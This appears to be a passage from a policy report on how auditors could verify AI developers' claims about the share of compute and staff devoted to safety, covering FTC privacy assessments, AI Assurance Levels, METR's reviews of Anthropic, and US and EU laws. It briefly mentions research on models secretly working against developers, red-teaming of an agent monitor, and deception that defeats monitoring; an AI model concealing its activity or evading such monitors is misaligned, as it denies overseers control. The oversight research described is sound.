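Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, blamed the design of the assessments. Facebook and Google had chosen engagements that start from management's assertions. Gray, who had worked at the FTC, argued that this could be circular, because the assessor could certify a privacy programme as reasonable on the basis of management's assertion that it was. Both companies also used their own checklists instead of a detailed set of privacy criteria from AICPA. Gray quoted a security expert who compared this to an athlete designing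 the high-jump bar, jumping over it and getting a certificate.

Gray's most important point is that, in such an assessment, an assessor who tests only the managers' assertions is unlikely to find a problem the managers have overlooked, because they won't have written an assertion about it. The FTC's privacy cases usually arise from something a company overlooked or failed to explain to users. Managers at an AI developer who had forgotten about a research cluster would likewise leave it out of their assertion.

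The charge of circularity is less convincing against assurance in general, because a practitioner is supposed to test an assertion rather than treat it as evidence for itself. Gray accepts that a properly designed attestation with enough detail "will look very much like an audit". The paper recommends separate assessments for a company's main products, a map of where users' data goes, and a check of the company's public promises about privacy. But if a company asserts only that a policy exists, even a careful test may involve little more than reading the policy.

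A problem disappeared from PwC's privacy assessments of Facebook because Facebook changed what PwC was testing. Facebook let phone makers such as Samsung and BlackBerry retrieve users' information after a certification process in which they stated how their software would handle it. In its first report, in 2013, PwC warned that Facebook had given it little evidence of checking those statements. Facebook then replaced this control with a requirement that manufacturers agree to its data use policy, and PwC found no exceptions in the next two assessments (MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019)). An AI developer could do the same with a safety share by loosening its definition after a practitioner had questioned some of the projects counted in it.

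The scope was also disputed. Emails obtained by the privacy group EPIC (2018) show FTC staff complaining that PwC's 2015 report didn't demonstrate how Facebook had dealt with the companies it bought. PwC replied that it had excluded affiliates that still operated independently, except where they used Facebook's own controls.

These assessments have a reasonable defence. Facebook (2013) called the first examination exhaustive, and Erin Egan, then its chief privacy officer for policy, said it had identified areas to work on (IAPP's *Will public release of privacy audits be the wave of the future*). PwC found the weakness in the checks on phone makers and told the FTC about it five years before the New York Times reported on the practice. In 2015 Facebook also added a control for acquisitions, which PwC then tested. An opinion that controls work reasonably well does not guarantee that no data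 will leak. Maureen Ohlhausen, an FTC commissioner, went further in a different case, arguing that the agency shouldn't fault a company's data security after an independent assessor had approved it.

Ohlhausen's argument would be much stronger if the assessor had chosen the tests. As it was, a company could write lenient assertions, pass, and use the opinion to defend itself. David Vladeck, who had promoted the orders as an FTC official, told MLex that the agency would probably write them differently now.

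In July 2019, Facebook agreed to a $5 billion penalty and a new FTC order. The FTC (2019) announced that the assessor must now collect and test evidence itself and can't base its findings mainly on what Facebook's managers assert. The order the FTC (2019) filed in court also requires the assessor to identify the evidence behind each finding and explain why it is sufficient. If Facebook changes a safeguard partway through a period, the assessor has to judge the new version for the time it was in effect and explain the basis for that judgment separately. This requirement would have made the change to the phone makers' control much easier to notice.

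Protiviti, a consulting firm, carried out the first assessment under these rules in 2021. Its 230-page report found gaps and weaknesses, and concluded that "substantial additional work is required" (MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*). *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (Protti, 2021), by Facebook's privacy chief for products, said that the agreement had already improved almost every part of the company's approach to privacy. Protiviti's verdict was harsher than earlier ones, which is consistent with the new rules having made assessments more demanding but doesn't prove it. The programme was only months old, a different firm did the work, and after Cambridge Analytica any assessor would have been wary of giving Facebook a clean report.

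### Does assurance make figures more accurate?

Sustainability reporting offers a larger comparison, because many companies publish figures for their greenhouse-gas emissions and only some pay for assurance. The comparison can't easily show whether assurance improves accuracy, because most of those companies chose for themselves whether to pay. A company with good meters and a careful environmental department will tend to report more accurate emissions and be more willing to invite a practitioner in, so the meters may be the reason its figures are better than a rival's. *The Effects of Governance on the Financial Reporting Quality of Nonprofit Organizations* (Yetman and Yetman, 2004) has the same limitation. It found that charities with stronger oversight reported more accurately, but this correlation could have other causes.

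Corrections are hard to interpret too. Suppose 20 out of 100 companies with assurance corrected an old emissions figure, compared with 10 out of 100 companies without it. The practitioners might have caught errors that the other companies never noticed, or the first group might have made more errors. Apple corrected its figure of 7.3 million tonnes even though EY's opinion did not cover it, so a correction doesn't show that assurance was responsible.

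A better test would follow companies before and after a law required them to obtain assurance, and compare them with similar companies just below the law's size threshold. Ideally, researchers would also recalculate a sample of emissions from fuel bills and meter readings to measure errors directly instead of counting corrections. ISSA 5000, the new sustainability assurance standard, should make practitioners' work more uniform, but it doesn't by itself require companies to hire one.

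Until such evidence exists, the charities' two sets of figures and JPMorgan Chase's account of its preparations are the more useful guides. They suggest that assurance can make a figure more accurate, partly because an organization has to write down its rules and reconcile its records. We can't reliably estimate from either how much more accurate a developer's safety share would become.

### How safety compute compares

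Apple's claim was the easiest to assure because the bond fixed the sum, Apple published its eligibility rules before spending the money, and a payment to a solar company leaves a record with both the payer and the recipient. Claims about safety resources resemble the four cases to varying degrees.

| Earlier claim | Amount being tested | Who wrote the rules | Closest claim by an AI developer | Main difference |
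|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's $1.6 billion | Part of a fixed sum | Apple, before spending | OpenAI's 20% pledge | OpenAI never stated its base in GPU-hours |
| JPMorgan Chase's $18.2 billion | New activity plus growth since 2019 | The bank | Compute or staff moved to safety | Developers have published no detailed baselines |
| A charity's fundraising costs | Part of each year's spending | Accounting standard-setters | Anthropic's 6% | No accounting standard defines safety work |
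| Facebook's privacy programme | None | Facebook, which could revise them | A process for allocating compute to safety | No regulator's order requires the check |

OpenAI could have made its pledge almost as easy to assure as Apple's. In July 2023 it could have stated how many GPU-hours it had secured, promised a fifth of them to superintelligence alignment, and published a definition of that term. A practitioner could then have added up the GPU-hours used by qualifying projects each year until the total reached the promised amount. OpenAI could also have promised annual examinations from the start, as Apple did, which would have made it awkward to stop them after a bad year.

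Anthropic's 6% has more in common with the charities' figures. It requires a complete total and a correct split, and the split depends on a judgment about purpose. Charities at least have common rules for how to classify a leaflet that also asks for money, and the EU's Digital Services Act gives online platforms common rules for reporting on their moderators.

Traceability is the hardest feature to copy. A cloud provider can confirm that it supplied the chips, much as a solar company can confirm that Apple paid it. But a solar farm's purpose is obvious, while the purpose of a research job appears mainly in the developer's own project records. Those records are easiest to trust if the developer fixed its definition of safety work before the measured week began.

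## What access and independence would the auditor need?

To test Anthropic's 6% figure, a practitioner would need complete usage logs, finance records, permission to write to suppliers, time with the people who classified the work, and the right to choose which jobs to examine. A claim about staff would also require payroll and personnel records. Developers have reasons to guard all of this, since the files showing what a job was for would also interest a competitor. If a developer withholds some of it, the practitioner may still reach a conclusion, though often on a narrower claim.

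| If the developer withholds | The practitioner could still reach a conclusion on |
|---|---|
| All usage logs | Total capacity, from supplier contracts, but not the safety share |
| The logs of some clusters | The safety share on the other clusters |
| Finance records and contact with suppliers | The split of the hours in the log, but not whether the log covers every chip |
| Payroll and personnel records | The compute share, but not staff numbers or staff time |
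| Interviews with the people who classified the work | The safety share, if proposals and code make each job's purpose clear |
| The choice of samples | The jobs that the company picked, and no others |

A developer that can't give the practitioner access to one cluster's logs should narrow its claim before the engagement begins, for example to "research on our three largest clusters". If it waits until the practitioner asks for the logs, the lack of access becomes a scope limitation, and the practitioner may have to qualify or disclaim the conclusion on the original claim.

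The auditor would need the right to choose samples, because the calculation depends on it. Suppose that a tenth of the 600,000 GPU-hours that the earlier developer labelled as safety work were something else. A random sample of 59 units would miss every error only about once in 500 attempts, but a developer that picked the 59 units itself could make sure that all of them were correctly labelled.

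A developer can grant this right without opening all its records. It could give the practitioner a list showing only a code number and the GPU-hours for each job, with a digital fingerprint of the full records. The practitioner would pick jobs from the list, and the developer would open only those jobs' files. The developer couldn't refuse to open many of them, because financial auditors normally count a selected item as an error if they can't examine it or find other evidence for it. If the developer refused to open three of the 59 units and the rest were correct, the practitioner could rule out only error rates above about 13%, and the true share could be as low as 5.2%.

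### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, covers access in much more detail than accounting standards do. Under its definition of a frontier AI audit, a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. The proposal grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

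| Level | Duration | Evidence about compute | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Mostly the company's own statements | Undisclosed systems and training runs, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | Records of how the company allocates compute, samples of training logs | Long-running concealment, problems outside the samples |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Detailed compute accounts with cryptographic proof of their origin | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
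| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They estimate, very loosely, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. For Anthropic, $1 million would be about 0.01% of what it spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. In January, they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year but the top two levels were not yet feasible.

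The names of the levels are confusing because AAL-1 is called "limited assurance", which is also an accounting term. An accounting level describes confidence in one written assertion, while an AAL also reflects how much of the company the auditor examined, for how long, and whether the auditor could have detected deliberate deception. A firm could therefore give reasonable assurance that a developer rented 50,000 chips in July after seeing much less of the company than an AAL-2 auditor would.

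Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take claims about compute use on trust, which is a more serious problem for a safety share. A practitioner under ISAE 3000 can't accept such claims on trust when usage logs exist, even for limited assurance. AAL-2 is the first level at which Brundage and colleagues list compute allocation records. Limited assurance on the 6% would therefore need the compute records of an AAL-2 audit, but not the rest of that audit, such as attempts to make the models misbehave.

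Resource claims are a minor part of this proposal. It gives a training compute figure as an example of what an auditor might verify, and would have auditors learn how a developer divides its hardware between development and deployment. But the main reason for tracking compute is to find models and training runs that the company hasn't disclosed. An auditor can notice that a large run is missing from the accounts without deciding whether it was safety research. The proposal therefore doesn't need the definition of safety work that a practitioner would need to test a claim about the share of resources devoted to safety.

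Brundage and colleagues concluded that frontier AI auditing, as they defined it, did not exist at the end of 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. The few with more access worked under confidential contracts that each developer negotiated separately, and they usually examined a model once instead of following the company over time. Brundage and colleagues count a 2025 review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, among the first AAL-1 audits, and three of the paper's many authors work at METR.

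### What METR has seen at Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of the argument, so METR could see what the public version left out.

METR's work the following spring is a better guide to auditing a resource claim, because METR had to check an internal survey. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and relied mainly on survey answers from 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists the non-public evidence METR received, which included the survey questions, details of how Anthropic followed up with participants,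 an internal review of the report, and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. The list does not include logs of compute use or records of staff time.

Even this access was enough to reveal an error. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met its threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. METR (2026) pointed out in its original review that one participant had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR knew this only because Anthropic disclosed it in correspondence. A practitioner with access to the individual answers could have found the error without being told.

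METR also objected that the lowest probability employees could choose in the survey was "<50%", which doesn't distinguish a 1% chance from a 49% chance. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence from outside the report. It recommended that Anthropic also track its spending on the various inputs to AI research. Those records would also help an auditor test a claim about the share of resources that goes to safety.

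METR got much deeper access that autumn, working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. On November 5 it reported that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic provided data on training and compute, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. This time the evidence included compute, but Infobae mentions no payroll or staffing records.

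The internal data changed the estimate. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model, while METR's calculation from benchmark scores gave 1.9 because it included unreleased models. METR could also say that it was "confident" that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). To say this, it needed to know how training compute had grown. To check the 6%, it would also have needed the thousands of smaller jobs that weren't part of training a new model, with a label for each.

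Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal, Infobae reports. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redactions included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks to faster progress. Such redactions were not typical of METR's earlier work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report disclosed.

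Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said METR had "complete independence" to form its conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work harder for others to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument for hiding the causes of faster progress, but it would be a poor one for hiding a safety share, because a rival can't build a better model from knowing that Anthropic uses 6% of its research compute for safety.

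### Embedded evaluators

Separately from that assessment, Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR employees had company hardware, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists three things the six can't see: customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. The first two exclusions would cause few problems for a practitioner testing the 6%, who could work with total hours for customer use instead of the customers' conversations. Architecture is harder to exclude, because the training code that shows what a job was for may also show how Anthropic builds its models.

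Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier conduct narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. METR, in the third, has similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. METR has reviewed two other sections of that report, on misalignment and automated research (METR). All three reviews concern risk, not Anthropic's safety resources.

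OpenAI followed in November 2026 with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and said the agreements also supported its commitments under the White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, the assessors can get access to model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

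None of the four agreements, as ITPro describes them, covers how OpenAI divides its compute or staff. This is a missed opportunity, because an assessor with access to source code and researchers could help judge whether a sample of OpenAI's projects counts toward the 20% pledge. Someone else would still have to supply the complete logs and the 2023 baseline. OpenAI has described the agreements as a first phase, with more embedded work to follow.

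### What staff can safely tell an auditor

The people who classified a project may know that its label is wrong, but they work for the company that chose the label. Kahn's sources on the Superalignment team spoke anonymously, and an auditor can't easily offer the same protection. If only three people worked on a project and the auditor questions its label, the company can probably guess who talked.

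METR's review of the staff survey shows a milder version of the problem. Five of the 16 employees first gave answers that implied a greater chance that Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Anthropic contacted them and later said that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model. METR warned that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. A practitioner should therefore speak to staff directly rather than rely on management's notes.

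The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, publish assessments promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access, CNA reports. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch. Brundage and colleagues would also add protected channels for whistleblowers and, at AAL-4, rewards for people who report unaccounted compute.

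Where staff have reason to be afraid, a practitioner should give more weight to what those staff wrote before the job ran, and treat a lack of complaints as very weak evidence that the labels are right.

### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it access and free tokens for running their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs access to do its work, and a company that disliked a report could offer less access next time.

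Accounting firms normally charge the company whose claim they test. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions treat income from one client as a threat to independence once it reaches about 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A $1 million engagement would be 20% of the income of an evaluator that earned $5 million a year. It would be a trivial share for one of the largest accounting firms, but such a firm might hope to sell the developer much more valuable consulting work. Brundage and colleagues want the field to move toward payment models that don't make auditors financially dependent on the companies they audit, and would require such models at AAL-3.

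The choice of reviewer matters as much as the fee. Anthropic and OpenAI decide who examines them, which experts quoted by CNA consider a threat to independence. Even without bribery, a developer could influence the outcome by choosing the most sympathetic of several qualified reviewers. Letting an outside body pick the reviewer from a list of qualified firms would solve most of this problem, although the developer would still have to agree to open its records.

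The most heated dispute has been over who controls publication. When METR reviewed the February risk report, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of the review. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything, and METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they were worried about trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. Under the arrangement announced that week, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute them in public without revealing the redacted material.

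Those terms are much better than a veto, but the November assessment shows how much a company can still remove with a right to redact. For a resource claim, the contract should let the developer keep details of the evidence confidential, but the practitioner alone should decide the conclusion and state any reason for qualifying it. Before anyone knows the result, the developer should also commit to publishing the report.

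Accenture has the clearest conflict of interest. Anthropic is working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, on model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. Accenture and Anthropic also each expect to invest $1 billion in the arrangement described earlier. If Accenture gave assurance on how much the partners had spent, it would be checking its own figures, which no practitioner may do. It would also be a poor choice to test the 6%, since it has a large commercial interest in Anthropic's success. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* gives two examples of the independence evaluators need, which are holding no shares in the developer and receiving no funding from it. Accenture might meet both conditions and still have that commercial interest.

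Anthropic says its partnerships with evaluators other than METR are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. This limits how much anyone should rely on Faculty's work for now, but it doesn't resolve the conflict. Faculty's technical tests could still be useful if Anthropic disclosed the relationship and another evaluator repeated some of them.

### Accountants and AI evaluators

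Accounting firms know how to test whether records are complete, draw a sample that supports a conclusion about the whole, and document their work so that an inspector can retrace it. They also have strong reason to be careful, since clients can sue them and regulators can fine them or bar them from practice. But an accountant probably can't tell whether a training script belongs to an interpretability experiment or a new product.

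AI evaluators are much better at that. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. People with those skills could also recognise a product experiment labelled as safety work. But METR said it lacked the expertise in biology or cybersecurity to investigate one of the claims in Anthropic's February report. During the autumn assessment, METR's understanding of possible bottlenecks also changed several times as it learned more, so even skilled people with 11 weeks of access can misread a company's internal data.

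The obvious answer is to use both an assurance practitioner and an expert in the field. ISAE 3000 allows this, but the practitioner must evaluate the expert's competence and objectivity, learn enough about the field to understand the work, agree on its scope, and judge whether the result is adequate. The practitioner remains solely responsible for the conclusion, even if the expert made a mistake.

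To check the 6% figure, an accounting firm might select the five largest safety projects and a random sample of the rest. Two AI experts would then classify each project under the company's published definition, without seeing the company's label or each other's answers. If both experts disagreed with the company about a project, the firm would normally count the company's label as an error. If the experts often disagreed with each other, the firm would have to question the criteria before judging the company's labels.

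Finding objective experts may be difficult, because many people who understand this research have worked for a developer or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members hold them if they disclosed it. An accounting firm's own ethics rules may be stricter.

The firm might prefer to use work that METR has already done at Anthropic. It would need to see METR's unredacted evidence, but METR's confidentiality agreement would probably prevent that unless Anthropic agreed. Contracts with embedded evaluators should therefore let them share their work with a practitioner bound by the same confidentiality terms.

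### Keeping trade secrets out of the report

An assurance report on a safety share can disclose much less than outsiders would need to check METR's November assessment. METR had to combine several kinds of evidence that were open to more than one interpretation, so readers need to see that evidence to judge its conclusion. An assurance practitioner, by contrast, tests one number against written rules, so readers need the number, the rules, a summary of the work and the conclusion, but not project names or code.

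A developer could keep its total compute secret by publishing an index of its safety compute next to the percentage. If safety work used 6 million GPU-hours in the first period and 7.5 million in the second, the developer would report 100 and then 125, and the practitioner would check both against the logs. Competitors would learn how fast the developer's safety compute was growing, but not how many chips it had.

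The criteria can't be secret, but a developer can describe examples of work it has already classified in general terms, such as "training a model to refuse requests for malware", without identifying a project. If the developer redacted a rule that added a tenth of its research compute to the safety total, a practitioner should refuse to give a conclusion that outsiders would rely on.

During the engagement, the greater danger is that the auditors leak something. Brundage and colleagues suggest having them work at the company's offices or on monitored devices, and dividing the work so that few people see everything. They also borrow the "clean team" from company mergers, where the people who see a rival's secrets take no part in decisions that could exploit them. Using the same accounting firm for several developers would make their figures easier to compare, but it would also give each developer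 more reason to worry about leaks. The firm could similarly keep anyone who had seen Anthropic's logs away from work for OpenAI for a year or two.

Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to a regulator, and give the public a summary or a redacted version. The public version should still state whether the company removed anything and whether the removed material mattered to the conclusion. In the earlier example of a report qualified because of a rented cluster, the company could reasonably hide the name of the cloud provider. If it also hid how many GPU-hours the cluster had supplied, readers could no longer work out a range for the safety share.

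## Who can require such a check, and what follows a false claim?

None of the main AI laws in force in November 2026 requires a developer to get independent assurance on a statement about its safety resources. But several laws punish false statements, and some of them could apply to a figure like Anthropic's 6%.

### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models, or about how the developers manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and tell the truth about whether they are following it. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million from these larger developers for each violation.

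Whether the ban covers a safety share depends on what the share measures. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example through a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. If a company claimed to use 6% of its research compute to prevent such incidents but used only 2%, it would probably have made a false statement about managing catastrophic risk. The same error probably wouldn't count if the figure consisted mostly of content moderation. Anthropic's 6% is closer to the first case, since it includes alignment and interpretability research.

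SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A clean assurance report would be useful evidence that a statement met both conditions. A developer whose managers had guessed the number would find it much harder to qualify for the exemption.

The law doesn't require developers to spend a set amount on safety or to disclose what they spend. But a developer that wrote "at least 5% of research compute" into its published framework would have to keep that promise, or publish a changed framework and explain the change within 30 days. It would have no such duty if it made the promise only in a blog post. This gives developers a reason to leave numbers out of their frameworks.

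SB 53 also protects certain safety staff who report a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone responsible inside the company. That list doesn't include outside auditors, so an employee who told one that a project's label was false couldn't rely on this protection. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

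Two other California bills from 2025 dealt with who does the checking. SB 813 proposed state-approved private bodies that could certify developers and give them some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to enroll with the state and follow independence rules. Neither had become law by the start of 2026, and any bill that hadn't passed when the legislative session ended on August 31 has to start again. AB 1405 addressed people who assess AI systems, so it might not have covered an accountant who tested only compute records. As introduced, neither bill would have required a developer to publish a safety share.

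New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state's attorney general will be able to sue large developers that fail to file required reports or make false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. As with SB 53, a resource figure is most likely to fall under the law if it appears in a required document or describes how the company manages catastrophic risk.

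Illinois' SB 315 goes further by providing for annual independent audits from 2028. If these audits test whether a developer follows its own safety framework, they will cover a resource figure only if the framework contains one. A developer whose framework has no such figure could pass every year without anyone examining how it divides its compute.

### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers resources in its safety and security chapter. A developer's management must oversee the allocation of appropriate resources, including staff, money and compute, to the people responsible for managing the most serious risks. The code sets no minimum and doesn't define "appropriate", so an auditor could confirm that the board had discussed the allocation but couldn't say whether it was enough. The chapter also calls for independent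 outside evaluators in some circumstances, but they test models and don't examine budgets.

Developers choose whether to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Signing gives a developer a way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information from developers and, since August 2, 2026, fine those that supply incorrect or misleading answers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.24 billion, so its maximum fine in 2027 would be at least $1 billion, roughly a thousand times SB 53's limit for one violation.

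The fine for misleading answers applies to what a developer tells the European Commission, not to what it publishes on its website. Anthropic could be fined if it repeated its 6% figure in reply to a formal request and the figure was misleading.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to four layers of oversight: internal controls over its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside "auditor or evaluator", and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

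According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditor's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could do this without learning what the controls cost or how many people run them, so the accord doesn't cover resource claims unless a company chooses to add them to the auditor's work.

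The signatories also have to disclose very little to outsiders. The reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the companies to publish them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method. Each company can therefore pick its own reviewer and, in practice, its own criteria. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could eventually provide better criteria.

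Nobody can enforce the accord in court, because the one-page document creates no legal duty. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that it leaves open whether its measures should later become law. Trump called it "morally binding". The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a statement of principles with voluntary commitments.

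If a company that signed the accord falsely told its customers that an outside auditor had tested its controls, consumer protection agencies could treat the statement as deceptive, even though the company had no legal duty to hire an auditor.

### What a prospectus covers

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion. The listing greatly increases the number of people who could sue over a false statement, but it gives shareholders little power to demand an independent check. Outside shareholders pressed JPMorgan Chase into one, but Anthropic's seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the vote, and a trust elects four of its seven directors. Public shareholders can therefore propose an assurance engagement but can't outvote the founders on it.

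A prospectus contains audited annual accounts, but it also contains much unaudited material, including the description of the business and the risk factors. A figure for the share of resources that goes to safety would appear in the business description, if at all. Readers easily confuse the audited and unaudited parts. IBTimes Australia's *When Is Anthropic's IPO?* described the company's results for the first half of 2026 as part of its "audited finances", though they were probably unaudited.

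The financial auditor still does some work on the unaudited part of the prospectus. Under American auditing standards, the auditor should read the whole document before it takes effect, and may notice a statement that contradicts the accounts. The auditor may also review the recent quarters, mostly through inquiry and analytical procedures. The banks selling the shares usually ask for a "comfort letter", in which the auditor compares selected figures in the prospectus with the company's accounting records.

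A comfort letter would probably not cover a safety share. The auditor may comment only on figures that come from accounting records or from records under the same controls, and a scheduler's log of GPU-hours usually doesn't qualify. The rules also discourage comments on the number of employees, except for a particular payroll period. An auditor might therefore agree that 40 people were on a safety team's payroll in June but say nothing about the 200 engineers who spent part of their time on safety. Investors don't see the letter, because it is addressed to the banks.

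The lack of an audit doesn't lower the company's liability. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable for a material misstatement anywhere in the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, even if the error was innocent. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably. For the audited accounts they can usually rely on the auditor, but for a figure on the share of resources devoted to safety they would have to show their own investigation. Many assurance firms would refuse to be named in the prospectus as the expert behind that figure, but if one agreed, directors and banks could rely on it and investors could sue it.

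Section 11 limits what investors can recover by measuring their loss from the offer price, which was $83 for Anthropic, even if they paid more. If an investor bought shares at the opening price of $111.50 and sued over a false claim about the proportion of resources devoted to safety when the price had fallen to $70, they could recover at most $13 a share. The company could reduce that amount by attributing part of the fall to something else. While the shares trade above $83, the investor could recover nothing. Investors would also have to trace their shares to the offering, which may be difficult because Anthropic's employees could sell some of their existing shares from the first day.

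Statements outside the prospectus, including blog posts, fall under Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud. Investors must prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Both rules create liability for false statements and misleading half-truths, but a company that says nothing about its safety share generally breaks neither, because no securities rule requires it to disclose the figure.

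### Material misstatement or aspiration

A misstatement is material if a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important. The staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has warned in guidance since 1999 that even a small misstatement can be material, for example if it hides a failure to comply with a regulation or a contract. The dollar amount behind a false safety share may be small. If Anthropic's real share had been 3% instead of 6%, the difference in cost would have been about 1% of its operating expenses. That difference would matter much more to investors if a law or a large customer had set a minimum of 5%. It would also matter more at a company that uses safety as a selling point than at one that rarely mentions it.

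Courts treat vague promises differently. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit over Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics, which the chief executive had broken, because it considered the code's standards aspirational. Amodei's message on the day Anthropic listed would probably get the same treatment. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that he promised to pace AI development, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of safety. He also said that the company would have to direct its talent toward checking its systems "even more so than it has already". That remark implies that Anthropic had already put talent into this work, but it gives no figure that an investor could disprove.

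Companies have had more trouble defending specific safety claims in court. After an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010, investors sued Massey Energy, a coal company that had promoted its safety record, and alleged that its published accident rates were false. In 2012 a federal judge let the case proceed. A safety share measures inputs rather than outcomes, but investors can compare it with records as they can an accident rate.

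The wording of a resource claim could decide the case:

| Statement | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| "Safety is our highest priority" | Aspiration |
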